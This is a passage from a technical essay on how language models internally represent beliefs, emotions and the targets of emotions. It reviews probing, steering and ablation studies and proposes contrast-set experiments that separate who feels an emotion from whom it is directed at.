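Beliefs raise a similar problem, and researchers have studied them in much more detail. To follow a story in which Noor doesn't see a coworker replace the oat milk with almond milk, a model needs to track both which milk is there and which milk Noor thinks is there. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used such stories to train linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. (A layer has many attention heads, each of which moves its own selection of information between tokens.) Probes on many heads could detect whether a statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting whether Noor believed it, but accuracy exceeded 80% for a group of heads in the middle layers.

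Steering showed that the model's answers depend on the difference between the two perspectives. Without steering, Mistral answered 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly. When Zhu and colleagues added a direction for "the character believes it, but it is false", accuracy rose to 66%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. A random direction had no effect on false beliefs. More surprisingly, the direction for the character's belief alone had no effect either, leaving accuracy at 30%.

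*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could also read both perspectives from models that process images as well as text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the representation of someone else's belief improves with model size and instruction tuning, but is more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt's wording than the representation of the truth.

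Some attention heads seem to specialise in either what a person believes or what is true. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had an AI research system look for the heads that matter when a text attributes a false belief to someone, as when James thinks the World Cup final is in Los Angeles. In the small model Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on the facts at 71%. Switching off a different group of heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100%.

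The most recent evidence suggests that models don't have separate machinery for reasoning about other minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared false beliefs with outdated photographs and with computer code. If Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and doesn't see it move, her belief about its location is out of date. A photograph taken before the move is out of date in the same way, and so is a copy of a list in a program after the original changes.

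In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same heads detected the mismatch in all three cases, with correlations between their effects ranging from 0.76 to 0.90. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. A direction from the photograph task shifted the answer by 23.2 logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens), slightly more than the 20.9 for a direction from the belief task itself. The heads therefore seem to detect that a record no longer matches the world, whether or not the record is in somebody's mind. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. They tested only one stored belief at a time and left the distinction between Alice's record and Bob's to future work.

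That open question is the most important one for emotions. The model can check a mistaken belief against a fact, but Anna's anger and Ben's fear can both be real. A detector for outdated records would not help the model keep them apart unless someone was hiding an emotion and the displayed feeling differed from the real one. When both people show their emotions openly, the model needs tags that distinguish one person from another. The closest evidence for such tags comes from the work on names, cities and drinks.

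### Two people who are each other's targets

In "Anna is angry at Ben, who is afraid of her," each person is the subject of one emotion and the target of the other. If the model only linked each emotion to the people involved, it would link both anger and fear to both Anna and Ben. "Ben is angry at Anna, who is afraid of him" would produce the same four links. To tell the two sentences apart, the model needs each link to also record the person's role. In the first sentence, Anna is the subject of the anger and Ben is its target, while Ben is the subject of the fear and Anna is its target.

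A grid could hold this information:

| Subject | Angry at | Afraid of |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben | – |
| Ben | – | Anna |

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B represent texts in which several people or things each have several properties. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. From the activation at a city name, a linear method using only two to five directions could recover both which person the city was linked to and how, such as whether the person came from there or lived there. When the cities were plotted along the two main directions, they formed a rough grid, with a row for each person and a column for each relation.

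The models also used this grid. When the researchers moved the activation for "Berlin" around the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for Jose's current home and fell with distance from that cell's centre. Shifting the relation in a question made the model favour the answer from the next column. Disturbing these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

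This is the best available model for how a target might be stored, but it differs from the emotion case in two ways. First, the rows and columns follow the order in which people and relations appear, so the column for "second relation" need not mean "afraid of" in another text. Second, each city in these texts occupies only one cell and never has properties of its own, whereas Ben has to appear both in the column of targets and as the subject of a row.

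Dawlah and colleagues tested how models represent who does an ordinary action and to whom. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either person could act on the other, and varied the noun order and grammatical construction, for 2,400 sentences per model. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the sentence identified the roles with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three models, so the activation does distinguish the person who acted from the person acted upon. But when the researchers trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, accuracy fell below chance in all three models. They attribute this drop to the probing set-up, but they have not shown that a single direction represents the one who acts, regardless of who that person is.

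The main question was whether the roles also appear in the "workspace", a small part of the activation that researchers can translate into a list of words. A probe's accuracy there was only 57% to 59%, no better than in a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads this list might therefore detect "Anna", "Ben", "anger" and "fear" but not who is angry at whom. However, in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the noun reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%. The workspace may therefore contribute to binding in some models even though a probe can't read the roles from it.

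*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to detect which name is linked to which country. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third checks whether a name and a country have matching values in the part of the activation that tags which items belong together. A version for emotions could find "Anna", "Ben" and "angry" and check which of them match. If it checked for only one kind of match, it would link both people to the anger, so it would need separate checks for who feels the anger and whom it is directed at.

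Word order affects where to look for these links. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that in earlier binding experiments, models gathered the information about a group at its last token. In "Anna is angry at Ben", that token is "Ben", the first place where the model can combine the anger, its subject and its target. In "Toward Ben, Anna feels anger", the model could combine them at "anger". In the stories about drinks, the character and the container also come first, and the model stores both of their tags at the drink.

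If the model does gather information about the anger at the name "Ben", the "angry" vector's score could rise there even though Ben isn't angry, and rise again whenever the text returns to him. In the 16 scenarios, such a rise identified the person feeling the emotion. Those scenarios avoid this ambiguity because nobody in them is the stated target of anyone's emotion. When a sentence includes both the angry person and the target, a high "angry" score at a name could mean that this person is angry or that somebody is angry at them.

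## Contrast sets that isolate the target of an emotion

One way to test whether a model distinguishes Ben being angry from Ben being the target of someone's anger is to compare texts that differ only in that respect. Two sentences that differ in a single respect form a minimal pair, and a contrast set is a group of such variations on one original text.

Researchers test language models with minimal pairs mainly to catch shortcuts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes tests of whether models make a verb agree with its subject even when another noun is closer. In "The letters from the landlord are late", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" a higher probability than "are".

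Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* for a similar reason. Test sets often have gaps that let a simple rule do well, so the researchers made small edits to existing test items that usually changed the correct answer. One item describes a secret agent with spy gadgets who has to stop a villain, and the edit adds a few words that give the gadgets to the villain instead. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items, by up to 25%.

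Gardner and colleagues call a model consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every text in the set right. A probe that identifies the target of an emotion 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every sentence right in only 43% of sets of eight. Guessing between two people would succeed in 0.4% of these sets. A probe that always picked the last name might do well on ordinary text, but it would never get a whole set right if the set varied the word order.

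Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model doesn't draw the right distinction, but passing doesn't prove that it does, because no set contains every relevant variation.

### What each comparison isolates

Each sentence in the table forms a pair with "Anna is angry at Ben".

| Second sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
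|---|---|---|
| "Anna is calm around Ben" | The emotion and the preposition | Both people and their positions |
| "Ben is angry at Anna" | The subject and the target | Every word |
| "Anna is angry at Carl" | The target | The emotion and the subject |
| "Anna is waving at Ben" | An action replaces the emotion | Both people, their positions and the preposition |

Comparing "angry" with "calm" isolates the emotion, much as the story-based vectors do, and shows nothing about targets.

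Swapping the roles in "Anna is angry at Ben" to get "Ben is angry at Anna" keeps the words the same but changes the subject along with the target. If a model represented only who is angry, its activations would still differ between the two sentences, and a probe could infer the target by elimination because only one other person is mentioned. Success on role swaps therefore shows that a model tracks roles, but not that it represents a target.

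Changing Ben to Carl keeps the subject constant, but it also changes a word. Activations after "Carl" will differ from those after "Ben" whatever role the two men play. We can avoid this problem by adding a bystander and comparing "Anna is angry at Ben, and Carl is watching" with "Anna is angry at Carl, and Ben is watching". Both sentences contain the same words and have Anna as the subject of the anger, but the target differs. The bystander also differs, which could account for a difference in activations even if the model had no representation of the target.

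### The double difference

To remove differences that have nothing to do with emotion, we can make the same change in a sentence without one and subtract its effect. Let h be the activation at the full stop of each sentence. The double difference is

D = [h(angry at Carl) − h(angry at Ben)] − [h(waving at Carl) − h(waving at Ben)]

Under the additive model used earlier for stories, each activation contains a term T for the target, whatever is directed at him, and an interaction ET for what this particular pairing adds. If we treat waving as one more value of e, the T terms cancel:

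D = [ET(angry, Carl) − ET(angry, Ben)] − [ET(waving, Carl) − ET(waving, Ben)]

In a toy example, each activation has three numbers, which represent anger, the name (1 for Ben and −1 for Carl), and the target of the anger.

| Sentence | Anger | Name | Target of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is angry at Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna is angry at Carl | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Anna is waving at Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
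| Anna is waving at Carl | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Replacing Ben with Carl changes the activation by (0, −2, −2) in the angry sentences and by (0, −2, 0) in the waving sentences. Subtracting the second change from the first gives D = (0, 0, −2), which removes the effect of the name and leaves only the code for the target of anger. In the sentences with a bystander, the same subtraction would remove the effect of who is watching.

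A model could represent the target and still give a double difference of zero. This would happen if it used one code for the target of any emotion or action, whether anger or a wave. The last column of the table would then contain 1 and −1 for waving as well, and D would be (0, 0, 0). Such a code is enough when only one thing in the sentence is directed at anyone, but in "Anna is angry at Ben and waving at Carl" it would apply to both men and not specify which of them she is angry at. We could compare that sentence with "Anna is angry at Carl and waving at Ben", averaging over versions with the two halves in either order. Any remaining difference would show that the model links the anger, the wave, or both to their own targets.

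A double difference can also be nonzero without a separate code for targets. For example, emotional sentences might make the model represent all names more strongly. If the name column contained 1.5 and −1.5 in the angry sentences and the last column were always zero, D would be (0, −1, 0). This points in the same direction as the plain effect of changing the name, so their cosine similarity is 1, whereas in the original example it is 0. Researchers should therefore check the direction of D as well as its length.

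The length of D alone is a poor guide, because two averages over real activations never match exactly, so D is never zero. A better check is to compute D for Ben and Carl twice, using separate sets of sentences with different subjects and settings. If the two results have a cosine similarity near zero, they are probably noise.

Waving is also an imperfect control because it is an action, whereas anger is a state, and because people usually wave at someone they like. A nonzero D might therefore reflect mental states in general, or the difference between hostility and friendliness. "Anna is thinking about Ben" would control for mental states, and "Anna is grateful to Ben" would show whether the effect is specific to anger or shared by emotions directed at people.

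Dawlah and colleagues used a related subtraction on a model's answers about ordinary actions. In one example, the model reads a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer, then answers "Who treated someone?" The score is the natural log of the probability of "doctor" minus the natural log of the probability of "lawyer".

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
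| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The score averages 8.56 when the doctor does the treating and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a difference of 10.25 due to role. Word order has a much smaller effect, with averages of 3.88 when the doctor comes first and 3.00 when the doctor comes second. The average over all four sentences is 3.44 in favour of the doctor, perhaps because doctors are the ones who usually treat people. Testing only sentences in which the doctor does the treating would mix this bias toward the doctor with the effect of role.

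### Word order, recency and pronouns

In "Anna is angry at Ben", the target is also the last person named, so a probe could succeed just by picking the name that comes last. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, addresses a similar shortcut by including sentences in which the person acted upon comes first. A model that always labels the first noun as the one acting gets these wrong. A similar sentence for emotions is "Ben is the one Anna is angry at", which puts the target first.

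A contrast set needs more than one alternative word order, because a probe can combine cues. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that if a set contains only active and passive sentences, a probe can predict the roles from the order of the nouns and the word "by". One of their experiments used twelve constructions instead, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man".

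Models may also favor the person mentioned last, regardless of the construction. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested how models interpret "she" in sentences like "Lavender frightened Kate because she was so terrifying". The verb affected the choice as expected in English and Chinese, but most models also favored the person mentioned more recently. In a contrast set for anger, the subject, the target and the bystander should therefore each be mentioned last equally often.

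Changing a pronoun can change more than an emotion's target. "I'm angry at you" and "I'm angry at him" also differ in grammatical person and in whether the listener is involved. *The Pain Axis* faced this problem because its messages harming the model used "you", while its messages about a user's suffering used "I". As a control, it tested kind messages that also addressed the model as "you". These scored −0.03 on the direction that the study had found for pain, compared with +0.43 for harmful messages and −0.35 for neutral ones. The pronoun can't explain the gap between kind and harmful messages, since both used "you". But kind messages scored 0.32 above neutral ones, so being addressed might explain part of the gap between harmful and neutral messages.

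Sentences with names avoid most of this. Ben and Carl are both men's names, so exchanging them doesn't change the gender of the target. Swapping the roles of Anna and Ben does change it, and a second set with two women or two men would show whether that matters.

### Causes, reversing verbs and usual targets

We can separate the cause of an emotion from its target by varying them independently. Either Ben or Carl loses the keys, and Anna is angry at either Ben or Carl, which gives four combinations. If a pattern follows the person who lost the keys even when Anna is angry at the other man, it represents the cause. A pattern that follows the target might still represent the person Anna blames, but blaming someone is close to what it means to be angry at them.

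Models keep track of who causes an emotion. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and Vicuna completed sentences such as "Gary feared Anna because" and "Gary scared Anna because". ChatGPT continued with a pronoun for Anna 95% of the time after "feared" and never after "scared". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. In both sentences, the likely cause of the fear is also its likely target, so these verbs can't separate cause from target.

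Verbs like "fear" and "frighten" help separate the target from the grammatical object, since Ben is the object in "Anna fears Ben" but not in "Ben frightens Anna". *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) lists about 40 verbs of each kind. "Envy", "pity" and "resent" work like "fear", while "annoy", "impress" and "disappoint" work like "frighten". However, the subject of "frighten", like that of "anger", is the cause of the emotion and may not be its target. "Anna is frightened of Ben" makes it clear that Ben is the target.

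Prepositions don't identify the target reliably either. *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024) describes the third group of verbs in linguists Adriana Belletti and Luigi Rizzi's classification, where the person who feels the emotion follows a preposition. The Italian for "Antonio likes cats" is "i gatti piacciono ad Antonio", roughly "cats are pleasing to Antonio". English has similar sentences, such as "Ben appeals to Anna". A probe that had learned from "angry at Ben" to pick the name after the preposition would pick Anna as the target here, although she is the one who feels the emotion.

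Finally, some emotions have usual targets. If the training texts contain tenants who are angry at landlords, contrast sets should include as many landlords who are angry at tenants. Names like Ben and Carl largely avoid this imbalance, since neither is an obvious target of anger. Guilt is best left out because its subject is also its target.

All versions in a contrast set should also go together into either the training data or the test data. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) did this with the sentence pairs in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, so that a probe couldn't match a test sentence to a nearly identical one in the training data.

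### Where to read the activations

A left-to-right model processes "angry" before it sees the target's name, so its activation at that word is the same in "Anna is angry at Ben" and "Anna is angry at Carl". Any difference there would come from a mistake in the experiment. At the names, much of the difference will come from the words "Ben" and "Carl" themselves.

The full stop is a better place to read the model, because it is the same token in both sentences and the model has processed everything before it. Denning and colleagues read three of their four models there. Some evidence also suggests that models collect emotional information at such tokens. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models represent sentiment at emotional words and also summarise it at punctuation marks and names. In one sentence-classification test, removing the sentiment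 direction eliminated 76% of above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss.

Another option is to add the same short ending to every text. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) computed directions for joy, anger and calm from the last-token activations of sentences that describe a situation and end with "I feel:". In texts that vary the target, an ending such as "That was on Monday." would move the last token further from the target's name. But the model might not carry information about the target into an irrelevant ending, so a null result there would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the target than a null result at the first full stop.

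The reading position also affects how we should interpret a probe's accuracy. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to and including "doctor", so the activation at that word contains no information about the doctor's role, and a probe reading it can do no better than chance. If half of the sentences are like this, even a probe that was perfect on the other half would be right only 75% of the time.

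When Dawlah and colleagues read activations at the token for the person in question and tested on people missing from the training data, accuracy was 59% to 64% in three models. These figures should be compared with the highest possible accuracy for their active and passive sentences, which was about 75%. They are modest evidence for a code for roles that works across different people, although the probe at the end of the sentence did worse than chance on new people. The result is not very clean, since in one model a probe on a random 16-dimensional part of the activation did better (71%) than a probe on the whole activation (59%).

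### Studies of who did what to whom

Experiments on ordinary actions give some idea of how well contrast sets might work for emotions. Early tests used a model's predictions. *What BERT is not* (2019) took its sentences from an experiment on brain responses. In one pair, a restaurant owner forgets either which customer the waitress had served or which waitress the customer had served. People completing the sentences chose a given verb 23 percentage points more often, on average, when it fitted the roles.

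Lee and colleagues compared the same kind of role swap with replacing one of the people, using 120 sentence pairs for each. In one replacement pair, an author hires either an illustrator or, implausibly, readers. They measured how much more surprising the verb was in the implausible sentence for several versions of the older models GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing a person had a larger effect than swapping roles, and role swaps had no effect on the smallest GPT-2. If emotions work similarly, changing Ben to Carl will change activations a lot simply because the word is different, while the effect of the roles will be smaller and easier to miss.

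Their third comparison contrasted a meal that someone "devoured" with a meal that was "devouring". Probes on the verb's activation distinguished these almost perfectly in all the models they examined. Lee and colleagues think the probes succeeded because the verb's ending always changed from "-ed" to "-ing" when the meal's role changed, so the ending alone was enough to tell the two versions apart.

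Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes on the activations of 864 grammatical subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text, then tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped, like "The onion chopped the chef". In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes mostly classified nouns by the word itself, so they labeled "chef" a subject because chefs usually do things. In higher layers, they classified nouns in both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy.

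Averaging over ordinary sentences would have hidden this change across layers, because the probes do well on those sentences even in the earliest layers. The same could easily happen with emotions. A probe could seem to find the target of anger in an early layer when it had learned only that people are often angry at landlords.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, to check whether a noun's general position explained their results. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did little better than chance when the words alone didn't suggest the right role, so a noun's approximate position was not enough to identify it. However, the study concerns grammatical subjects and objects, which don't always match who feels an emotion and toward whom.

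Denning and colleagues separated grammar from roles by comparing role swaps with passives. For each of 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", they made a version with the roles reversed and a passive version with the same meaning. In all four models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the original was more similar to the reversed sentence than to the passive. The 120 students who rated similarity judged the passive to be closer to the original.

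The researchers then looked for role information that overall similarity might have missed. Using the twelve constructions described above, they trained a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones, and tested it on new constructions. Accuracy was mostly below 60%. At layer 5 of GPT-2, the best case, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions. A single attention head in BERT reached 79%, compared with a rough human equivalent of 70%. This suggests that models extract roles through attention but represent them only weakly in their activations.

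The low figures for activations may partly reflect the design of the classifier, which received only the difference between two sentences' activations. Suppose a model perfectly encodes who gave the milk, as +1 for the man and −1 for the woman. The difference between two sentences is then 0 when the roles match, and either 2 or −2 when they are opposite. A linear classifier uses a single threshold, so it can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. If half the pairs match and the rest are split evenly between 2 and −2, it would be right at most 75% of the time, even though a probe on single sentences could identify the giver perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that roles have a small effect on overall similarity than that activations lack role information.

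Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much models learn about semantic roles from predicting text alone. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million parameters excluding embeddings. They then froze the models' layers and trained a linear readout to find the words in a sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and correct words, from 0 to 100.

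| Model | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Trained on text, then frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| All parameters trained on the questions | 44.6 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict text added 12 to 19 points over untrained layers, so it teaches models something about roles. However, the readout could also adjust the embeddings, which may have improved its scores. Before the models were trained on the task, probes on their layers scored only 10 to 26, though Griffiths and Musolesi trained these probes on just 500 examples and the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

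Activations probably contain information about who did what to whom, given these studies and the near-perfect accuracy of Dawlah and colleagues' probes on familiar pairs of people. It is much less clear whether a simple code for roles works across different people and sentence constructions. A probe for the target of an emotion could also fail to generalize across them.

### A proposed test for emotions

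No published experiment appears to vary the target of an emotion in this way and examine a model's activations. The closest studies do only part of this. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the emotions of two speakers and of two people in a sentence, but not the targets of those emotions. Li and colleagues labelled the object of an emotion separately from its cause, but tested only the models' answers. The design here is therefore an untested proposal.

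A basic contrast set could have 16 texts. Anna is either angry or waving at Ben or Carl. Either Ben or Carl has lost the keys, and the text mentions the target either before or after the bystander. One text would be "Carl lost the keys. Anna is angry at Ben, and Carl is watching." Researchers would repeat the set with many other names, events and emotions, and with constructions like "Ben is the one Anna is angry at". They would read the activations at the final full stop in every layer, since role information may appear only in later layers.

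The main measurement would be the double difference, D, averaged over who lost the keys and over word order. If D for Ben and Carl has the same direction whether Anna or Dana is angry, and isn't just a stronger version of the effect of the names, the model represents the target of anger differently from the target of a wave. If D is close to zero, the mixed sentences, with anger at one man and a wave at the other, would show whether a general code for targets can distinguish the target of the anger from the target of the wave.

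Short sentences like these are easy to control, but they differ from most text in which emotions matter, so a second stage could use stories. The prompt that Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude specifies only the character who has the emotion. A new prompt could ask for stories about three characters in which one is angry at one of the other two, without using the word "angry". Researchers could then extract a vector for anger at each person and subtract the corresponding vector for stories in which the same character helps or visits that person. If the differences found in the short sentences also appeared in these stories, a preposition or the position of a name would be a much less likely explanation.

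## What probes and steering can show about a target

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on this contrast set, and it predicts with 90% accuracy whether Anna is angry at Ben or at Carl. The result could support three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The target can be decoded | The probe beats chance on texts outside its training data, and beats methods that use only the words |
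| The decoding generalises | The same probe works on names, verbs and sentence forms that were absent from its training |
| The model uses the information | Changing the pattern changes whom the model treats as the target, and an equally large change elsewhere does not |

Dawlah and colleagues' probes identified roles almost perfectly for familiar pairs of people but did worse than chance on a new pair. This supports the claim that roles can be decoded for familiar pairs, but not that the same pattern encodes roles for other people. Even a probe that generalised perfectly could be reading a pattern that has no effect on what the model does.

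### Control tasks and held-out texts

In Llama-3.2-3B, an activation has 3,072 numbers, so a linear probe has at least 3,072 weights. With fewer training sentences than that, the probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Accuracy on the training sentences therefore means little, and even accuracy on new sentences can come from memorising individual words.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Khan and colleagues, crediting Hewitt and Liang, describe them as a way to separate what a model encodes from what the probe can learn. For targets, a researcher could assign an arbitrary colour to each of several hundred names and train the probe to predict the colour from the activation at the name. If the probe scores 90% on whether a person is the target and 88% on the colours, it can learn facts about individual names, so the 90% may come from memorisation.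 If it scores only 55% on the colours, memorisation is a much less likely explanation.

A control task doesn't detect real regularities in the texts, though, such as tenants usually being angry at landlords. Researchers have to catch those by choosing carefully which texts to hold out.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives an example from geography. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B predicted the latitude of places from their names with an R² of 0.89 when the held-out places were a random sample. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, R² fell to −0.22, worse than guessing the average latitude for every place. The probes had mostly learned to sort places by country, which did not help on a continent missing from their training.

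Probes for targets need similar splits. A random split puts the same names, verbs and word order in both the training and test sets, so a probe could learn unrelated patterns for Ben and Carl as targets and still identify both in new sentences. Testing on new names requires a probe that doesn't answer with a name, since it would have no weights for names it hasn't seen. It could instead classify whether the person just mentioned is the target. To test new verbs and sentence forms, a probe trained on sentences like "Anna is angry at Ben" could be tested on "resents" or on "Ben is the one Anna is angry at". The strictest test changes names, verbs and sentence forms together. If the probe fails, changing them one at a time shows which changes it fails on.

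### What the words alone give away

A probe can also look impressive because the task is easy. One way to check for this is to use static word vectors. Programs such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText compute a fixed list of numbers for each word, based on which words tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over each text, much as Hollowell did with a model's embeddings, but without using a language model.

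Sofroniew and colleagues' full set of stories is not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions, written by the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the same prompt. He computed a vector for each emotion in much the same way as for Claude, but from the static lists, and tested them on topics missing from the training stories. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random story about an emotion scores higher on its vector than a random story about another emotion.

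| Method | AUC | Stories assigned to the right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors from averaged stories | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41% to 51% |
| Static vectors for the emotion words, with no stories | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28% to 33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% |

The ban on emotion words therefore excludes less than it seems to. One of Claude's "desperate" stories never uses that word, but its main character faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and the words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. Similarly, when Barenholtz removed every human-written comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

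This weakens the argument that emotion vectors must represent concepts because they detect emotions in new stories that don't name them. It doesn't show that Claude's vectors contain only word associations. Barenholtz reports no score for a language model on the same emotion stories, so we don't know how much better a model would do. He could make that comparison on the sentences in *The Pain Axis*, where static vectors separated pain from controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. Averaged word vectors also can't explain the effects of steering, or cases like the Tylenol prompts, where only the dose changes.

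*From Encoding to Generation* includes another baseline, TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. On ten emotions, TF-IDF reached 54.6% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the probe. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so TF-IDF achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over chance.

An average over ten emotions can hide differences between pairs. The same study found that close pairs such as "afraid" and "terrified" were harder to separate than emotions with distinct meanings. A TF-IDF score for each pair would show whether the activations help most when the two emotions are described in similar words. Descriptions of anger at Ben and anger at Carl should share even more words than descriptions of fear and terror do.

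In a contrast set where both versions contain the same words, averaged word vectors and single-word counts can't do better than chance. A probe that does better must use something besides vocabulary, but perhaps only which words are adjacent. In "Anna is angry at Ben, and Carl is watching", the word pair "at Ben" identifies the target, so a fair baseline for short sentences should also count word pairs. That baseline would fail on sentence forms it wasn't trained on. In longer stories, vocabulary can help identify the target, because a story about anger at a father will contain different words from one about anger at a landlord. Averaged word vectors might then identify the kind of target quite well without any information about who is angry at whom.

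### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

A linear probe can fail to identify the target even when the activation fully determines it. Suppose a model tags people by order of mention, as models do in some binding tasks, and stores two numbers. The first is 1 if the text mentions Ben before Carl, and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the target is the man mentioned first, and −1 if he is the man mentioned second.

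| First number | Second number | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ben |
| 1 | −1 | Carl |
| −1 | 1 | Carl |
| −1 | −1 | Ben |

Multiplying the two numbers always gives 1 for Ben and −1 for Carl. But a linear probe can only add them with fixed weights and compare the total with a threshold, so it gets at most three of the four cases right.

Linear probes miss information about emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* found that a small neural network could read emotions from the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B considerably better than a linear probe. Both did best around layer 10 of 16.

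A more flexible probe may compute an answer that the model has not. Even if the activations contain little more than the words and their order, a powerful enough probe could learn to parse "Anna is angry at Ben" by itself. In the same study, adding an emotion's direction reliably changed the model's answer after layer 9, but not in the early layers. The early signal may therefore be in a form that the rest of the model can't yet use, at least not through that direction.

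A probe may also miss the target because the information is at a token the researcher did not read, or in the keys and values that attention uses, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggested when their probe for lasting emotions failed on natural text. A null result for targets would be more convincing if the same kind of probe, using the same tokens and amount of training data, identified the subject.

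### Removing a pattern to see whether the model needs it

To test for use, researchers can remove a pattern and see whether the model's answers get worse. Any removal disturbs the activations, so they need to compare it with an equally large disturbance elsewhere. Khan and colleagues did this for sentiment in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their eight emotion vectors add up to zero, so they span a space of at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed the part of each activation that lay in this space,

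h′ = h − βQQᵀh

and asked the model whether a text was positive or negative. The columns of Q are seven directions at right angles to each other that span the emotion space, and β sets how much to remove, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

For comparison, Khan and colleagues also removed seven random directions. Random directions may hold a much smaller part of an activation than emotion directions do, so they scaled the removal of the emotion part by a factor β, chosen separately for each text, to make the two changes equal in size. For example, suppose the random directions hold 0.7% of the activation's squared length and the emotion directions hold 7%. The squared size of the change is proportional to β², so β ≈ 0.32 makes the changes equal (0.32² × 7% ≈ 0.7%). The table gives the accuracy lost beyond the loss from random removal, using the emotion vectors before any cleaning.

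| Texts | 0.5-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| Film reviews | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

Only the results for tweets stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 600 tweets, 2.39 points is about 14 extra mistakes. The models seem to use something in the emotion space when they judge tweets, but the effect is small. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that the mechanism is specifically emotional, since the space may also contain general sentiment information.

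Random directions are also a useful check on steering. When Khan and colleagues steered with 50 of them, at least one changed the sentiment answer more than their uncleaned direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotions did. The cleaned direction had a larger effect than all 50.

A researcher can also check whether a part of the model matters for other tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* copied activations from one text into another and found that the attention outputs in layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B could transfer the emotion label. When the task was instead to name the first word of a text, the final layers mattered most.

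A researcher could remove the double difference between anger at Ben and anger at Carl, then ask the model whom Anna is angry at. If the model uses that direction, its answers should be less accurate than after a random removal of the same size. It should still be able to say how Anna feels and whom she is waving at.

### Steering with story-based vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues did not design their story-based vectors to specify a target, so their steering experiments show how Claude behaves when researchers steer it toward an emotion without choosing whom the emotion is directed at.

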